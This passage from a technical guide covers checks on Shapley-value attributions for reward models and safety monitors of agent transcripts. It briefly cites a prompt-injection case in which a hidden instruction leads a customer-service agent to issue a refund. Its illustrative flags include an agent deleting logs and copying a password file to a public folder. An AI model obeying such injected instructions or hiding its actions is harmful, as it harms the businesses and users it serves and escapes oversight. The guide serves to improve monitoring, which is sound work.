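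A fixed order also gives the credit for shared evidence to whichever step comes first. Frye and colleagues trained a classifier to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each divided into 178 time steps. With time-ordered shares, importance fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, since the later steps contained similar information and added little. Ordinary Shapley values remained fairly even across the recording, but they used the marginal rule, so the order was not the only difference between the two methods. If an agent deletes one log at step 3 of a transcript and another at step 9, step 3 may receive almost all the suspicion, and a small share for step 9 doesn't mean the second deletion was harmless.

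When a step becomes suspicious only in hindsight, the later step that exposes it receives the credit. For example, if an agent copies a file to a public folder at step 2 and step 8 reveals that the file contained passwords, the credit goes to step 8. It marks the moment when the judge had enough evidence, which may be long after the harmful act.

The step with the largest share also need not be the cause of the agent's behavior. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. A judge's score might jump when the agent issues the refund, even though the agent made the decision earlier. The paper's method changes a step and checks whether the outcome changes. *AgentHallu* (2026) similarly replaces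 a faulty step with a correct one and has the agent redo everything after it. This avoids later steps that refer to something that never happened, but it requires a working copy of the agent and its environment, which someone reviewing a flag may not have.

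## Checking an attribution before relying on it

Shares can add up correctly and still be misleading. The checks below begin with repeating the calculation and end with writing new text, so a user can stop early if an easy check fails.

### Repeat the calculation

The easiest check is to recompute the shares with a different random seed. If different parts rank highest, the analyst has sampled too few coalitions, or the scores themselves are noisy. The difference is not evidence about the model. The remedy is to sample more or to merge the parts into fewer, larger players.

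Delaunay ran a similar check on decision models, which answer a fixed question with probabilities instead of text and are used for tasks such as sorting requests or blocking malicious prompts. For questions with several possible answers, KernelSHAP's word rankings from 128, 256 and 512 coalitions correlated with its ranking from 1,024 at 0.67, 0.79 and 0.84 on ten inputs. Even with 512 coalitions, about one in six of the words in the top fifth differed from those in the 1,024-coalition ranking. That ranking is itself an estimate, so the true errors could be larger.

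Agreement between runs, like a narrow confidence interval, shows only that the calculation is precise.

### Change how the gaps are filled

The next check is to recompute the shares with a different replacement rule, and then with a different background distribution. If a share hardly changes, a reader can worry less about how the analyst filled the gaps. If it changes a lot, the analyst should find the coalitions whose values moved most and read the texts that produced them. Those texts may be nonsense, or the parts may be so closely related that the data can't separate them, as with the citations and reference lists that always occurred together. In either case, anyone reporting that "this sentence added two points" should also state the replacement rule.

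For single tokens, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, describe a rule that could serve as the second one. They average over every token that could have stood in the same place, weighted by how likely a language model finds it given the text on both sides. A language model normally predicts only from the left, so they use Bayes' rule:

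$$P(\text{token} \mid \text{left}, \text{right}) \propto P(\text{token} \mid \text{left})\; P(\text{right} \mid \text{left}, \text{token})$$

Shilpika and colleagues use these weights to measure how a prompt token affects the probability of a response. They don't compute Shapley values, but a developer could get the conditional value for a text with one token missing by averaging a reward model's scores with the same weights.

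Treating agreement between explanation methods as confirmation of an attribution is risky, as Xie and Al-Moubayed show. They compared Shapley values with two gradient-based methods on the sentiment probes described earlier. These probes take their input from a sparse autoencoder, whose features ideally each stand for a recognisable idea. For the probe with a small neural network, the three methods' rankings of 116 features had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of each feature's measured effect on GPT-2's predictions.

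The three methods agreed perfectly on the linear probe because they all reduce to the same formula there, but they matched the measured effects no better. Methods that share a formula or a baseline therefore count as one piece of evidence. The agreement also did not reveal that the shares explained the probe while the experiment measured the language model.

The same study shows how easily a comparison can make one kind of explanation look better than it is. Across 100 sentences, a feature's share for a given sentence predicted the size of the effect of switching it off much better than its average share over many sentences, with correlations of 0.41 and -0.27 for the linear probe. However, many features with large average shares were already zero in the given sentence, so switching them off did nothing. Among active features, the advantage disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for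 the neural network, where the correlations were 0.08 and 0.37. Single-sentence shares still predicted the direction of an effect better, but their correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 were too weak to be of much use.

### Include a part that cannot matter

An analyst can check an attribution by including a part of the input that the model is known to ignore. For example, if the software around a reward model removes ticket numbers before scoring a support conversation, the analyst can add the ticket number as a player. Under the marginal or baseline rule, its share should be zero. If the replacements for the other parts are the same with and without the ticket number, a nonzero share means there is a bug, such as a replacement step that also shifts the rest of the text. If the analyst draws fresh replacements each time, the share will be slightly off zero, and its size shows roughly how much noise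 to expect in the other shares.

The conditional rule needs a different version of this check because it can correctly give credit to an unused feature that accompanies a used one, as it did with the bullet points that the reward model ignored. The analyst should shuffle the unused feature's values across the data so that they no longer carry any information. If the shuffled feature still receives a clear share, the estimate of the conditional distribution is poor. The feature's share before shuffling shows how much credit the rule gives it for correlation alone.

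Sarpong and Commey describe a related check that changes the model instead of the input. The analyst replaces the trained weights with random ones and explains the same text again. If the highlighted words stay the same, they reflect the text or the explanation method rather than what the model learned. Two older gradient methods for images failed this check. Passing it is only weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong about both models.

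### Plant a shortcut and look for it

A harder check is to give the model a known shortcut and see whether the method finds it. For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey recommend adding a telltale word to the training data, confirming that the trained model relies on it, and checking whether the explanation ranks the word near the top. The confirmation matters because the model may not learn the shortcut, in which case the method would be right not to find it.

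Delaunay planted shortcuts in the instructions, without any training. The models judged how urgently a hospital patient needed care, and the instructions included an extra rule, such as answering "immediate" if the note mentioned "velvet" or "cobalt". The notes were otherwise routine, and without the rule the models gave "immediate" a probability below 2%. The smallest model followed about a third of these rules, while the larger ones followed 88% to 97%. For the cases in which a model followed the rule, the table shows the percentage of top-ranked words that were triggers.

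| Planted rule | Deleting one word at a time | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two words is enough | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three words is enough | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two words are needed | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Deleting one word at a time misses redundant triggers, because the remaining trigger keeps the probability near 1. KernelSHAP finds them because it also scores texts with every trigger removed. When a note also contained a decoy word that the instructions mentioned but shouldn't trigger the rule, KernelSHAP always ranked the real trigger first. About a quarter of the positive credit still went to other words, so the rest of the ranking may be unreliable even when the top word is correct.

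The shares couldn't show whether a rule needed one trigger or both, because two equally important words receive equal shares either way. For this, Delaunay measured interactions between pairs of words:

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

averaged over sets $S$ of other words. In the pasta answer, this is 1 for sentences A and B, the extra point they earn together. It is positive when both words are needed and negative when either is enough. With three redundant triggers, the interactions identified the rule correctly in 89% of cases when computed from log-odds and 57% when computed from probabilities. When both words were needed, probabilities did slightly better, at 100% against 92%.

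If a method misses a planted shortcut that the model is known to use, its failure to find a real one is little evidence that none exists. But finding "velvet" is only weak evidence that the method can find subtler biases, because a code word that moves a probability from 2% to 98% is far easier to find than a preference for length spread over 300 words. A developer worried about length should plant a length bias, for instance by adding 0.01 points per word to the reward model's output before computing the shares.

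### Deletion tests and their circularity

Papers most often test attributions by removing the parts with the largest shares. Let $T$ be those parts. Two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(T)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the top-ranked parts are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those parts are kept, so lower is better. In the pasta answer, sentence A has the largest share. Removing it lowers the score from 3.5 to 0.5, a comprehensiveness of 3, and keeping only A gives a score of 2, a sufficiency of 1.5. If the explanation had wrongly ranked C first, comprehensiveness would have been 0.5 and sufficiency 3.

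We calculated the shares from a table of eight scores that already included the scores for both of those altered answers. The test therefore checks whether the shares summarise the table well, but not whether its scores mean anything.

Suppose a guard classifier gives "Please explain how vaccines work" log-odds of -4, and was not trained on any message that begins with a mask token. Masking "Please" raises the log-odds to 1, so the calculation gives the word a large negative share, which suggests that politeness makes the message look safe. A deletion test that also masks "Please" finds the same 5-point increase and seems to confirm the explanation. But the classifier may also give "Explain how vaccines work" log-odds of -4. If so, the word had no effect, and the mask token caused both the negative share and the deletion test result.

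Delaunay's audit shows that the choice of replacement affects such tests. The table gives the average comprehensiveness, measured in probability, for the smallest model on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Words removed | Deleted | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP's top words | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.46 | 0.29 |

Delaunay reports that masking made the explanation methods look worse, and suggests that the mask token is unfamiliar to these models. The results for random words are better evidence of this, because masking random words lowered the probability more than deleting them in all four settings tested. Some of the drop therefore came from the mask itself. A comprehensiveness score is hard to interpret without the score for random words as a comparison.

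The choice of scale also matters. Across four models, Shapley values computed from log-odds did significantly better than those computed from probabilities when the test measured the fall in log-odds (adjusted p-value 0.004), but there was no detectable difference when it measured the fall in probability (0.606). This is partly another case of a method doing well on a test that resembles it. On yes/no questions about the same sentence pairs, the smallest model's log-odds values did worse than its probability values on both measures.

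A failed deletion test is more informative than a passed one. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a version of the language model BERT that detects dementia from speech transcripts with about 83% accuracy. Integrated gradients highlighted filler words, transcribers' marks and words about the picture that patients had to describe. When the researchers masked the words that supposedly supported a dementia diagnosis, the predicted probability of dementia fell only slightly or even rose. BERT's original training included mask tokens, so unfamiliarity with them is less likely to explain this result. The researchers didn't run this test on the study's SHAP values.

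To avoid unrealistic inputs, researchers can remove the top features from all the data and train a new model. If its accuracy falls much more than after random removal, those features were important. But the new model can switch to a correlated feature that the old one ignored. If a reward model uses only reference lists and we remove them, a retrained model can use the citations instead and perform just as well, so a correct explanation of the original model would fail the test. The test therefore suits conditional shares better than marginal ones.

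### Edit the text realistically

A realistic edit tests an attribution independently because it produces a text that the attribution calculation never scored. Before editing, the analyst should write down which way the score should move if the attribution is right, and then rewrite the passage so that the text still reads naturally. It also helps to rewrite a passage with a small attributed share by about as much, for comparison. If both edits change the score equally, the change may come from the rewriting itself.

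The change in score from editing a passage needn't match the passage's share exactly, since passages that work together split the credit for their joint effect. But if the passage with the largest share in a response is carefully edited in several ways and the score doesn't change, the share probably comes from redundancy or from strange coalitions, and nobody should act on it. For reward models, the edited response pairs described earlier provide this test.

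Attribution detects additions to a text better than deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing a sentiment to neutral sentences, and separately deleted the only sentiment word from others. They then tested whether Shapley values could identify the internal features whose activity had changed. The Shapley values scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet GPT-2's prediction moved in the right direction for 77% of the deletions, so most of them did affect the model's output. The researchers suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

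Shapley values also can't attribute a reward model's low score to something missing from the answer. If an answer about medicines scores badly because it has no warning about side effects, the missing warning is not a player, so the Shapley values attribute the low score to sentences that are present. Explaining the difference in score between this answer and a version that includes the warning would solve this, but someone has to think of the warning first.

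### Do better test results help the people who use explanations?

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping a reviewer. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection. The participants saw a model's risk score for cases of suspected fraud, credit risk and similar problems, sometimes with a chart of Shapley values. The researchers compared eight ways of filling in absent features and kept the rest of the screen the same.

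None of the eight versions of the explanation reliably made people's decisions more accurate, but several made people more confident. Compared with no explanation, the conditional version raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 58%. The marginal version raised them by 11%, which could be chance. The version rated clearest drew each missing feature separately, which ignores all relationships between features. Standard quality measures, including a deletion test, were not positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features are supposed to be easier to read, but they were associated with lower confidence.

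The calculation was also less accurate for some versions. To save time, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a network to predict each set of shares. The network and a slower calculation agreed on the top feature in 80% of cases for the marginal rule, 63% for the conditional rule and 53% for a version based on counterfactual examples. The conditional and counterfactual versions increased confidence the most, so the accuracy of the shares does not explain the increases.

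The finding on accuracy is less certain than the one on confidence. For the version that did best, the 95% interval for the change in the odds of a correct decision runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 74%. If people were right 70% of the time without help, the upper end would raise that to about 80%, a valuable improvement. The data were also tables, not transcripts. Even so, anyone who adds highlighted text to a safety monitor's flags should measure whether reviewers make better decisions, because reviewers who feel surer may check less.

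### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even exact Shapley values have limits. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer from an attribution about a model's behavior near the input, such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the score.

Suppose responses have 100, 200 or 300 words, equally often, and two reward models score only length.

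| Words | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | -2 | 5 |
| 200 | 3 | 3 |
| 300 | 5 | -2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

Length has a share of 1 in both model A and model B for a 200-word response. Adding 100 words would raise the score by 2 in model A and lower it by 5 in model B. Someone who sees only the share must give the same advice about adding words for both models, and that advice will be wrong for one of them.

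The theorems generalise this example. They assume that the shares are linear and add up to the difference from a reference (efficiency), and that the class of possible models is rich enough for a model's behavior to change far from the input without changing nearby. Neural networks easily meet the last condition. Under these assumptions, any procedure that uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model's local behavior has worst-case rates of correct detection and correct rejection that add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin would also achieve.

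The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues concern what users can safely conclude from Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey summarise them as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is too broad because Shapley values satisfy both efficiency and linearity. The theorems don't apply if we know that the model is linear, because dividing a feature's share by the distance of the feature's value from its average then gives its weight. They also describe the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee based on the shares alone, but they don't show that shares are usually uninformative about models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs, such as realistic edits, that answer it.

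### A decisive feature with a share of zero

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) constructed classifiers for which irrelevant features receive larger Shapley values than relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take.

The same problem occurs in a small reward model that scores every refusal 1, and other answers 2 if they are polite and -2 if they are rude. Half of all responses are refusals and, independently, half are polite. The response to explain is a polite refusal.

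| Present | Value |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| refusal | 1 |
| politeness | 1.5 |
| both | 1 |
| **Share of refusal** | 0 |
| **Share of politeness** | 0.5 |

A refusal scores 1 whether or not it is polite, yet politeness receives all the credit. Refusing adds 0.5 when it is considered before politeness and subtracts 0.5 when it is considered after it, so its average contribution is zero. The marginal and conditional rules give the same result because the properties are independent.

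Shapley values divide the difference between a response's score and the average score among the response's features. They don't identify what guarantees a score. In this model, refusals score better than the average of the other answers but worse than the polite ones, and a share of zero is a fair average of those two differences. A reader therefore can't take a zero share to mean that a feature is unimportant. The four values in the table are more informative than the two shares.

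In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) have since proposed repairs that keep Shapley's formula but change the value function. In one version, a coalition is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise, so the refusal receives 1 and politeness 0. This version suits small classifiers with a few possible outputs. For a reward model that reads text, perhaps only the complete response guarantees the exact score, so every sentence would receive an equal share.

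### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on assumptions, which they organise into five choices that a study should state. Three of these apply to Shapley values, namely the value function, the reference and the distribution of replacements. The other two, a path between inputs and a rule for passing credit back through a network, belong to gradient and backpropagation methods. The list below adds the output, the players and the checks from this section, and is filled in for an imaginary explanation of the score a reward model gives to an answer about a refund.

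| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Raw score of one answer, 4.1 |
| Players | The answer's eight sentences; the prompt stays fixed |
| Value function | Marginal, averaged over 50 replacements per coalition |
| Replacements | Sentences from answers to other support questions |
| Reference | Average score with all eight sentences replaced, 1.2 |
| Result | Apology 1.4, refund instructions 0.9, other six sentences 0.6 in total |
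| Sampling error | All 256 coalitions scored; standard error from replacements about 0.06 per share |
| Second rule | With gaps rewritten by a language model, the reference is 2.6 and the shares are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Unused part | Ticket number, removed before scoring: share of 0.00 with shared replacements |
| Planted shortcut | One point added for the word "lighthouse": the share of its sentence rose by 1.0 |
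| Realistic edits | Removing the apology from 40 similar answers lowered the score by 0.3 on average, with a standard error of 0.1 |
| Supported claim | The reward model slightly favors an apology in refund answers; the share of 1.4 overstates the effect of removing one |
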